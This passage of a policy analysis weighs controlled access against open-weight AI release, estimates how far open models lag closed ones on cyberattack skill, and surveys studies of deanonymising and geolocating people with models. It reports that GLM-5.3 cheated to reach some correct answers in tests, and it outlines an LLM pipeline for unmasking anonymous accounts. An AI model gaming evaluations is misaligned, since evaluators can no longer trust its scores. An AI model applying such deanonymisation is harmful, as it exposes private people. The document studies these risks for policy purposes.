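Two of Commey's simplifications matter a lot. The first is that a group has either an adequate substitute or none, which leaves out a criminal whose model writes excellent scam emails but poor exploits. The second is that each group finds its substitute independently, although a rival's open release reaches everybody on the same day. The more substitutes come from open releases, the closer the two rates should be, and the remaining difference comes from theft, distillation and the ability to run the file. That ability varies a great deal. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, which a small hospital does not have.

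### When release beats control

In a simplified version of the model, Commey asks how quickly sophisticated adversaries must find substitutes before release becomes the better policy. Faster substitution makes controlled access worse because adversaries have the capability for longer. It does not affect the outcome of release, which gives them the capability from the start. As substitution gets faster, release therefore steadily improves relative to controlled access, so the better policy can change at most once, from controlled access to release.

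The switching point depends on two quantities. The deficit is the amount by which release would do worse than control if sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute. The full harm is what those adversaries would do with the capability if they had it from the first day. Control cannot prevent all of the full harm, since the adversaries eventually find a substitute. At the baseline rates, 73 per cent of it happens anyway. Release is the better policy when the share that happens anyway is larger than the deficit divided by the full harm. Calling that ratio θ:

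threshold substitution rate = discount rate × θ ÷ (1 − θ)

If the deficit is half the full harm, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so release is better if adversaries need less than about 2.9 years on average. If the deficit is 80 per cent of the full harm, the threshold rises to 1.4 a year, and release is better only if they need less than about 8.5 months.

Sometimes there is no threshold. Opportunistic misuse or permanent losses may be so severe that release would be worse than withholding even if every sophisticated adversary already had the capability. Or the benefits may be so large that release would be better even if those adversaries could never otherwise obtain it. In both cases, the choice depends on the size of the harms and benefits, so evidence about how fast capabilities spread cannot settle it.

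Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute for the model. Withholding the model then leaves the state as capable as before and deprives defenders of a tool. Control is still justified if the opportunistic misuse and permanent losses it prevents outweigh what defenders and other users lose. But its supporters would have to defend it on those grounds, because they could no longer argue that it holds back the state.

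### Head starts for defenders

A defender-first window is an attempt to get the benefits of delay without holding up the defenders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a real programme of roughly this kind. For the window to give an exclusive head start, the selected defenders must put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability as:

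chance of success = deployment rate ÷ (deployment rate + substitution rate) × (1 − e^(−(deployment rate + substitution rate) × length of window))

The part before the multiplication sign is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that somebody finishes before the window closes.

If defenders take about five months on average to deploy protection (a rate of 2.5 a year) and adversaries find substitutes at the baseline rate of 0.95 a year, a one-year window succeeds with probability 0.72 × 0.97, or about 0.70. If defenders instead take two years on average (a rate of 0.5) and adversaries take three months (a rate of 4), the probability falls to about 0.11. Faster patching would help a lot, but a longer window would hardly help, since even an endless one would succeed with a probability of only 0.72 in the first case and 0.11 in the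 second.

The formula describes one representative deployment. A bank that patches its systems in time counts as a success even if the local clinic was never invited. The reach figure is the only part of Commey's model that represents how many defenders are covered. The model also leaves out the possibility that a selected defender leaks the weights.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, judged head starts more favourably. In their game, a laboratory decides how long attackers must wait for a new model, and an attacker and a defender then race over a few software flaws in weekly rounds. The attacker must find a flaw and write an exploit, while the defender must find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. To estimate how often each step succeeds with a given model, Landolt and colleagues gave benchmark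 results to five experts simulated by GPT-5.1.

By those estimates, an attacker with Mythos Preview needs about seven weeks on average to build a working exploit, and a defender with the same model needs about ten to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly twelve weeks, so the patch usually comes first. The game's other results follow from these timings. When both sides moved together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender was hardly better off. Giving the defender a 24-week head start brought it back down to 0.27. Across the model releases that Landolt and colleagues examined, a head start beat both immediate release and a complete embargo in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations.

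But they assume that the attacker stays one generation behind until the laboratory ends the window, and cannot steal the new model, distil it or download a rival's. In Commey's formula, a 24-week window succeeds about 58 per cent of the time at the baseline rates, and about 37 per cent if adversaries need only three months to find a substitute. So the case for head starts is considerably weaker than the 80 to 95 per cent figure suggests, unless the laboratory has good reason to think that nobody else is close.

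### How far the ranking depends on the inputs

Since nobody knows the true inputs, Commey varied thirteen of them at once and found the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6 per cent of combinations, a defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right, and they depend on the range of assumptions considered. Controlled access was best in 7.7 per cent of combinations when the ranges were narrower and 32.3 per cent when they were wider, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 per cent.

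The table shows which inputs matter. It lists how often controlled access was the best policy when one input was in the lowest or highest quarter of its range and the other twelve varied freely.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries' speed at finding substitutes, relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Amount of opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Extra benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
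| One-time losses under control, such as a break-in at the provider | 25.8% | 12.7% |

The relative speed of adversaries matters, but opportunistic misuse and the benefits of openness matter more. With the other inputs at the baseline, severe opportunistic misuse favours control if sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes, and a defender-first window otherwise. Someone who expects large gains from competition and local use will tend to favour release. The result also depends on how much protection a large and varied group of defenders provides. As that input rose through its range, the share won by safeguarded open weights increased from 26.8 to 60.4 per cent.

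Commey lists the crucial inputs that remain unmeasured, including how long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute and how much harm is done by attackers who could not act without a public release. Researchers do measure the lag between closed and open-weight models, but that is a different quantity, because a thief need not wait for the open model and a small organisation may be unable to use it until long after it appears.

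### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Commey takes the substitution rates as given, but they rise as training gets cheaper, a trend that Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) studied in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over roughly that period, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed every nine months. Together, those trends would make training about 160 times cheaper in four years, reducing a $1,000 cost to about $6.

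Cheaper training has an access effect, because more people can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, because a given budget buys a better model. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both with a very large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. As training gets cheaper, the large developer reaches a dangerous capability first, followed by the company and eventually the individual. By then the large developer has a better model. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes the same two effects: the Chinese company's efficient methods let others recreate existing abilities with fewer chips, but also let American companies with far more chips build stronger models.

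This supports the moderate version of the claim, that control affects when disruption comes and who benefits but does not prevent it. Dangerous capabilities start with a few leaders and then spread, and those leaders can use the interval to prepare. They could also use their newer models for defence, for instance to find software flaws before weaker models can. Publishing the weights ends the interval at once, because others no longer have to pay for training.

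The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves accuracy on that task. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that something similar will happen to AI generally, because each further increase in computing power improves a model by less. Even companies whose spending grows exponentially faster than everyone else's would eventually have little advantage.

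A year later, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), a group that included the same three researchers, qualified this in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They proved that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure without a limit, the gap usually persists, and closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, an extremely slow rate.

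The same two models can look close or far apart depending on the measure. By one estimate, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much computing power for training. If a leader always has 90 times as much as a follower, it therefore always makes half as many mistakes. When the follower is right 90 per cent of the time, the leader is right 95 per cent of the time, a gap of five points. When the follower reaches 99.8 per cent, the leader is at 99.9, a gap of a tenth of a point.

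The distinction between tasks with a performance limit and contests probably separates much privacy work from much security work. Sorting intercepted messages by topic has a natural limit, so cheap models should eventually do it about as well as the best ones, and controlling the best models will then protect few people from this kind of surveillance. Breaking into a well-defended network is a contest, and Pilz and colleagues point out that even a small lead can be very valuable in contests such as trading or a lawsuit.

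Some evidence supports both effects. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Computing power accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, which is consistent with a lasting lead for the biggest spenders. Meanwhile, the computing power major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell about fiftyfold. The data do not cover models from 2026, so the balance may have changed since.

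Smaller developers may also benefit less from new methods than larger ones, although Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes the same improvements for everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that many improvements help mainly at very large scale. Developers at the frontier gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while small ones gained far less. If that is right, independent development by small groups is a slower route to a substitute than one would expect from falling average costs, and theft, distillation and open releases matter more.

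### What happens as both sides get stronger

The release models mostly ask who has a capability. The effect of giving it to both sides also depends on how strong both already are. Garfinkel and Dafoe, whose software example showed better flaw-finding helping attackers at first and defenders later, set out four general conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop attacks there.
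- With enough effort, the defender can cover every point.
- Before that stage, attackers can find points that the defender has covered poorly.
- An attack that fails at every point fails altogether, and an attack that gets through somewhere does some damage.

A wall along a border meets all of them. Half a wall is nearly useless because an attacker can walk around it, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much.

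Missile defence probably does not meet the condition about covering every point. In a standard model, the defender fires the same number of interceptors at each incoming missile:

missiles that get through = missiles launched × (chance that an interceptor misses)^(interceptors per missile)

If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has a 20 per cent chance of missing, 4 per cent of the missiles get through, or on average 0.4 out of 10 and 40 out of 1,000. If both arsenals keep growing, so does the damage. The defender never reaches the safer stage, because interceptors packed closely enough to block every path would get in each other's way.

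Defenders can come closer to finding every flaw in a piece of software if they find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that attackers and defenders who use automated tools may find more of the same flaws than human experts would, which would help the defender. If both sides ran identical searches, the attacker would find nothing that the defender had missed.

That seems to conflict with Landolt and colleagues' finding that a shared model helps the defender little in their game. The results differ because Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, while Landolt and colleagues make the defender write, test and ship a patch and then wait for people to install it. A better model doesn't speed up installation. Whether wide access to strong models makes software safer therefore depends largely on how quickly patches reach users.

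*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, points out that the safer stage arrives only if companies invest in it. A school district that never runs the scanner stays in the dangerous stage however good the scanner becomes. Some fields may have no safer stage. Pilz and colleagues warn that an excellent protein-predicting model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a worse model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity.

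For these reasons, a single verdict on whether AI favours attack or defence would not be very useful. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that "offense-defense balance" can refer to how often attacks happen, how much damage they do or how difficult they are, and these can change in different directions.

### Where privacy enters

Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition is that a defender who covers a point can stop attacks there. Privacy often fails this condition because nobody can patch an exposed fact like a program. When it fails, more searching by both sides exposes more people, and this trend is not guaranteed to reverse.

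The release models barely represent this. Landolt and colleagues deal only with software flaws. Commey includes privacy in the yearly benefit figure, along with competition, local control and the ability to inspect a model. A hosted service that spied on its customers would lower the figure for controlled access, but the model does not quantify the drop or represent who would suffer.

The adversaries in Commey's analysis are also outsiders whom the laboratory wants to keep out. But the threat may be someone with authorised access, such as a provider that reads its customers' requests or a government that searches its citizens' messages. Commey acknowledges that surveillance, censorship and political capture enter the analysis only through the benefit figure and the one-time losses. So a police force with gated access would count as a defender, even if it used the model mainly to watch the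 government's critics.

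## How long a capability stays exclusive

Commey had to guess how quickly adversaries find a substitute for a withheld model. They might steal one, but thefts are hard to date because thieves hide them. Anyone can look up how long an open-weight model took to match a particular closed one, a delay called the capability lag. For models released in 2025 and 2026, estimates of this lag range from about two to ten months.

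### Working out a lag

In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared it with closed models on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. The first publicly available closed model to score at least as high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

lag = 4 November (Kimi's weights appear) − 1 September (Fable 5.1 appears) = 64 days

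By 3 December Raschka put the same model 93 days behind. Neither score had changed, but another 29 days had passed without a better open model. Fable 5.1's level stayed exclusive to closed models for 64 days. The 93-day figure instead measures how dated the best open model was by early December.

We can't predict from either number when an open model will match Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 against Kimi's 337. Researchers can calculate a lag only after an open model has caught up, so a capability that open developers find unusually hard to reproduce is missing from the averages until they succeed.

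The finishing date also needs care, because a model's weights can come out after the model itself. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Individual releases also vary a lot. Raschka counted 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026.

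### General ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many benchmark tests. In October 2025 it estimated that open models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since the start of 2023, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. For a while in 2024 there was no gap, because the open model Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

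In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months so far that year. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. Test scores are noisy, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results and treated the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag rises to six months if the open model's score has to be strictly higher.

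The rise from three months to four is poor evidence that open models are falling behind. The choice of rule changes the estimate by more than one month, and Epoch also changed its method between the two figures. The 2025 figure averages how long open models took to reach each level of the index, while the 2026 figure averages the lag across days.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, using data from the evaluator METR. METR rates a model by how long a human would need to do the tasks it completes half the time. Closed models could manage tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. But task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends lasted, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though either trend could easily change before then.

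### Skill at cyberattacks

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more detailed study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones.

The models first attempted 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. A technical person who knew little about security could do 18 of them, while 25 needed an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five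 months older.

AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

From these results AISI concluded that open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time at cyberattacks. AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from few simulations, and because a model that can hack may still stall when it loses track of a long plan. The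 simulated networks also had nobody defending them.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, found a similar lag of 5.7 months between closed and open models, using 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The length of attack task that the best models could handle had also been doubling every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as those the best closed models could handle at the time.

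The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was level with an American model four months older on cyber tasks and with one six months older overall. CAISI had earlier found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier overall, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

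GLM-5.3 was the first real test of whether open models would repeat the large jump that AISI saw in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) estimated that it trailed Mythos Preview by about five months in building exploits. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's cyber index, which covers more than exploits.

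### Kimi K3 and the uneven gap

How far a model trails the leading ones depends heavily on the skill. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in a text ranking by the evaluator Arena. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until the month before, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Judging by that ranking alone, the gap appeared almost closed.

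A joint British and American test a week later produced different results. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the hardest goal, making the browser run any code the attacker likes, while the strongest closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5.

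Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs. The company Irregular also found, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, that Kimi K3 could finish multistage attacks in a set where GLM-5.2 had solved nothing, though Kimi K3 solved nothing in a harder set. An attacker who needs only a weakly defended target may have an adequate substitute long before an attacker who wants to break into a modern browser does.

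### What pushes the estimates up or down

Every published estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones starts counting when the closed model becomes available or is announced, but its developer has the model earlier. If a company tests a model privately for two months and open models match it four months after release, the company was ahead for six months. Epoch AI lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too short. The private period matters most to people who fear that a laboratory or its government will misuse its lead. It matters less for giving defenders a head start, which can't begin until they have the model.

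Training for particular tests also makes open models look closer than they are. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 81. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, the scores were 42 and 78. The gap may be smaller on the public test partly because that test is easier, and the best models get similar scores near the top of an easy test. But Epoch AI also reports that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones.

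Some scores are wrong because the model cheated. GLM-5.3 reached some of its correct answers in Irregular's tests this way, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also warn against judging all models by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects what people cared about when they wrote it.

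Weak elicitation, where testers make little effort to get the best out of a model, has the opposite effect. AISI made no special effort with the open models, so it probably rated them slightly too low. The effect can be large. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress, which is more than most estimates of the lag. A patient criminal with a good setup could therefore get more from an open model than a quick official test suggests.

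CAISI also tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, an advantage that customers don't get. A criminal using the ordinary service runs into those safeguards, so an open model may already be the better tool for them, even with a lower score.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is harder to account for. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises it as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's poor exploit scores. That would make sense if closed services mostly refuse to write exploits, since the training data collected from them would then include plenty of good essays and programs but few exploits.

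If distillation explains much of the catching up, open models may take longer than the usual lag to match a model that only a small group can query. Nearly all the closed models in these comparisons were on general sale. GLM-5.3 is not a clear exception, because although Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in cyber skill, since April. Nobody has yet seen how long open developers take when every laboratory with a capability withholds it.

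### What it takes to run an open model

AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices, pairing each open model with the closed one it resembled on the short tasks:

| | One 100-million-token network attack | One short task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

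Attackers can make up for a weaker model by repeating the attack. For the price of one attack with either Claude model, an attacker could run about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is one in ten, and each attempt is independent, about eleven attempts would match the 70 per cent success rate of the best closed model. But the one-in-ten figure comes from a single success, and on a real network the failed attempts might set off alarms.

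These prices are for renting the model from someone who has already bought the machines. Someone who wants privacy from the host, whether a hospital with patient records or a criminal, has to control the hardware. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. In the compressed form that CAISI tested, each weight takes one byte, so the weights alone need about 753 gigabytes of memory. A good gaming graphics card has around 32 gigabytes. CAISI ran the model on data-centre chips.

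Kimi K3 is nearly four times as large, with 2.8 trillion weights according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. An intelligence agency can run it on the day it is released, and a competent gang can rent servers to run it. A person with a home computer has to wait for smaller models to catch up, which takes up to a year according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

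### A shorter window for defenders

The middle of AISI's range is 5.5 months, close to Lyptus's 5.7. If adversaries take 5.5 months on average to find a substitute, they find about 2.2 a year (12 ÷ 5.5), compared with 0.95 in Commey's baseline. With the higher rate in Commey's formula, and defenders still taking about five months on average to deploy protection, the chance that a one-year defender-first window succeeds falls from about 0.70 to about 0.53.

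| Average lag | Substitutes per year | Success if waits vary as Commey assumes | Success if the lag is always the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 months (Commey's baseline) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 5.5 months | 2.2 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 4 months | 3.0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 3 months | 4.0 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The last column shows how much the result depends on the distribution of waits. Commey's exponential distribution includes many very short waits, in which adversaries find a substitute within weeks. Real lags seem to vary less, so the true figure for a 5.5-month lag is probably between 0.53 and 0.68.

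The calculation also assumes that the next capability will spread like recent ones, that the open model is an adequate substitute, and that adversaries can use it at once and have no quicker way to get the capability. If a state could also expect to steal the weights at a rate of 0.3 a year, the chance would fall from 0.53 to 0.50. The defenders' five months is only Commey's illustration, but it is the input defenders can influence. To raise the chance back to 0.70, they would have to deploy in about ten weeks.

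A capability therefore stays exclusive only briefly, at least while some capable developer keeps publishing its weights. A plan that needs a few companies to keep a cyber capability to themselves for years will probably fail. But a few months can still determine whether people are protected. Landolt and colleagues allow ten weeks to ship a patch and nine to install it. Those 19 weeks just fit into a 5.5-month lag, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag would end before the patch shipped. Waiting for the update is itself dangerous. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 can turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users receive the update.

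When a capability stops being exclusive, defenders without the chips or staff to run a large model have to wait longer for a substitute they can use. Adversaries can therefore get one before defenders do, even when every substitute is an open release.

AISI warns against extending its results to other abilities, and for much surveillance the lag behind the newest model doesn't matter. Schneier warned about automated spying in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading closed model. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that an open model caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months. Since 2024, anyone with the recordings and a suitable computer has been able to do that kind of spying without a provider of closed models.

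## Experiments on identifying and profiling people

Phones and bank cards made it cheap to track where people go, but a shortage of listeners still limited mass spying on what they say. AI removes that limit because its owner can run as many copies of a model as they can pay for. Schneier (2026) adds in *AI and Spying* that AI makes it possible to spy on the past. An analyst can ask who started a rumour last year, or whom a person confides in, even if nobody had that question in mind when people sent the messages. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026), written with Jon Penney, predicts that people who expect such surveillance will censor themselves. It argues that same-sex relationships became accepted only because some people could first live in ways that the law and their neighbours condemned.

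Experiments have tested how much a model can work out about a person from ordinary text and pictures, which is a narrower question than whether AGI disrupts privacy and security. Some also compared open-weight models with closed ones. If open-weight models do nearly as well, keeping the best models' weights private protects few people from being identified.

### Guessing facts from what people write

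Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Beyond Memorization*. They collected 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and spent about 112 hours working out the writers' ages, locations, incomes and five other attributes. They then gave the comments to nine models. In one example, a writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

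GPT-4's first guess matched a careful human reader's answer for 85.5 per cent of the attributes, and one of its first three guesses matched for 95.2 per cent. The human reader could also use a search engine and see which forum each comment came from. Staab and colleagues estimated that the model did the work for 1/100 of the human cost and in 1/240 of the time.

The open-weight models were well behind, with the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 scoring 66 per cent and the smallest 51. That gap matters less to an advertiser sorting a million accounts by sex or region, who can tolerate one wrong guess in three, than to someone looking for a particular person, who can't.

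### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Postcode, date of birth and sex together can identify about 87 per cent of Americans. Most people who post under invented names have still stayed anonymous, because matching rambling posts to a real person took a skilled investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do this matching instead.

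The researchers needed cases where they knew the right answer but would not expose anyone. They found people who had openly linked two of their accounts, then removed the links, names and usernames. They also split one person's posts into two sets and treated each set as a separate account.

In the first experiment, an AI agent with web search received descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. It named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Its recall (the share of people it found) was 67 per cent, and its precision (the share of its answers that were right) was 90 per cent. Each search cost $1 to $4. The agent also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed, though Lermen and colleagues could not be certain of those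 matches.

For larger numbers of accounts they used a fixed procedure with four steps:

1. A model summarises each account's posts as a list of traits, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby.
2. A program converts the summaries into lists of numbers and finds the most similar ones in the other set of accounts.
3. A model compares the closest candidates and picks one, or none.
4. The attacker ranks the matches by confidence and keeps only those above a chosen threshold.

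The table shows how many people this method found when the threshold was strict enough for 99 per cent of the matches to be right. The older method is adapted from one that researchers used in 2008 to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings.

| Task | Candidate accounts | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
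| Match a Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about 0% | about a third |

People who write little are still fairly hard to find. On the film forums, the models had only people's opinions about films to work with. At 90 per cent precision, they matched 3 per cent of the people who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

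A larger crowd gives less protection than one might expect. For the LinkedIn task at 90 per cent precision, the results roughly fit this line:

recall in per cent = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

On the trend line, each tenfold increase in the number of candidates lowers the attacker's recall by about nine percentage points. Measured recall fell from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent with 89,000. Extending the line gives 45 per cent with a million and 27 per cent with 100 million, but the last figure is for a pool over a thousand times larger than any tested.

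In these tests the right person was always among the candidates, which a real attacker can't count on. Suppose an employer checks 10,000 anonymous accounts and only 100 belong to its staff. If the attack finds half of those 100 and wrongly matches 1 per cent of the other 9,900, it produces 50 correct names and 99 wrong ones. To avoid so many wrong names, the employer would have to set a stricter threshold and accept fewer matches. Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, an attacker could find about 9 per cent of those matches at 90 per cent precision.

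The models they name were all closed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Their results therefore show that the attack works, but not whether withholding weights would prevent it.

### The same task with open-weight models

Wen and Li (2026) made that comparison in October in *AgentDoxx*. They generated 822 interviews about using AI at work, each based on public facts about a real person who had once answered questions on Reddit under their own name. After removing names and other direct identifiers, they tested whether 15 combinations of models and settings could identify the speaker, usually allowing up to ten web searches per interview.

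The five best set-ups identified between 47.0 and 48.3 per cent of the speakers. Two used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which were therefore at most 1.3 percentage points behind the best closed model tested. The closed models tested included GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but not the strongest available that autumn, such as GPT-6 Astra, which might have done better.

Web search made a much bigger difference. Kimi K3 gave a confident answer for 39 per cent of the interviews with search and 12 per cent without it. When Wen and Li kept only the answers that the six strongest set-ups marked as high-confidence, precision rose from 18–45 per cent to 89–97 per cent. An attacker can therefore run an open model on thousands of people and discard the doubtful results without checking any by hand.

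The largest closed models may keep an advantage when they have to recall the name from memory. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the writer of a single text without search or a list of suspects. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 55 per cent of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had ever been public. It also gave the usernames behind 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users.

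Identifying authors from their prose works only for people whose other writing was probably in the training data. Claude Opus 5.5 named the authors of 92 per cent of stories by writers it described as very familiar, and of none of the 91 by unknown writers. On the related task of telling human from AI prose, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 94 per cent. This is indirect evidence that Kimi may also be worse at naming authors.

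An attacker who already has a short list of suspects needs much less. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports a test in which the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B was given only a scientific paper's title and abstract and chose the author from five researchers in the same field. It was right 42 per cent of the time, about twice the 20 per cent expected from random guessing. Human judges were right 11 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, so they are a weak comparison. Qwen2.5-72B has about a tenth as many weights as GLM-5.2 and needs correspondingly less hardware.

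### Photographs and personal profiles

The gap between closed and open-weight models was wide for photographs. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models. The researchers removed all location data from the files, so the models had only the image. On pictures like those people post on social media, GPT-4.1 placed 61 per cent within a kilometre of the right spot, while the best open-weight model, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, placed 36 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than the Qwen model, placed 60 per cent.

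Most of those pictures contained writing, such as a shop sign. On random street views from around the world, GPT-4.1 guessed within 100 kilometres of the true location only 12 per cent of the time, and the Qwen model 2 per cent. So a holiday photo taken outside a café is much easier to locate than a picture of an ordinary road. The models in this comparison are all well over a year old, and the gap may have narrowed since, as it did for text.

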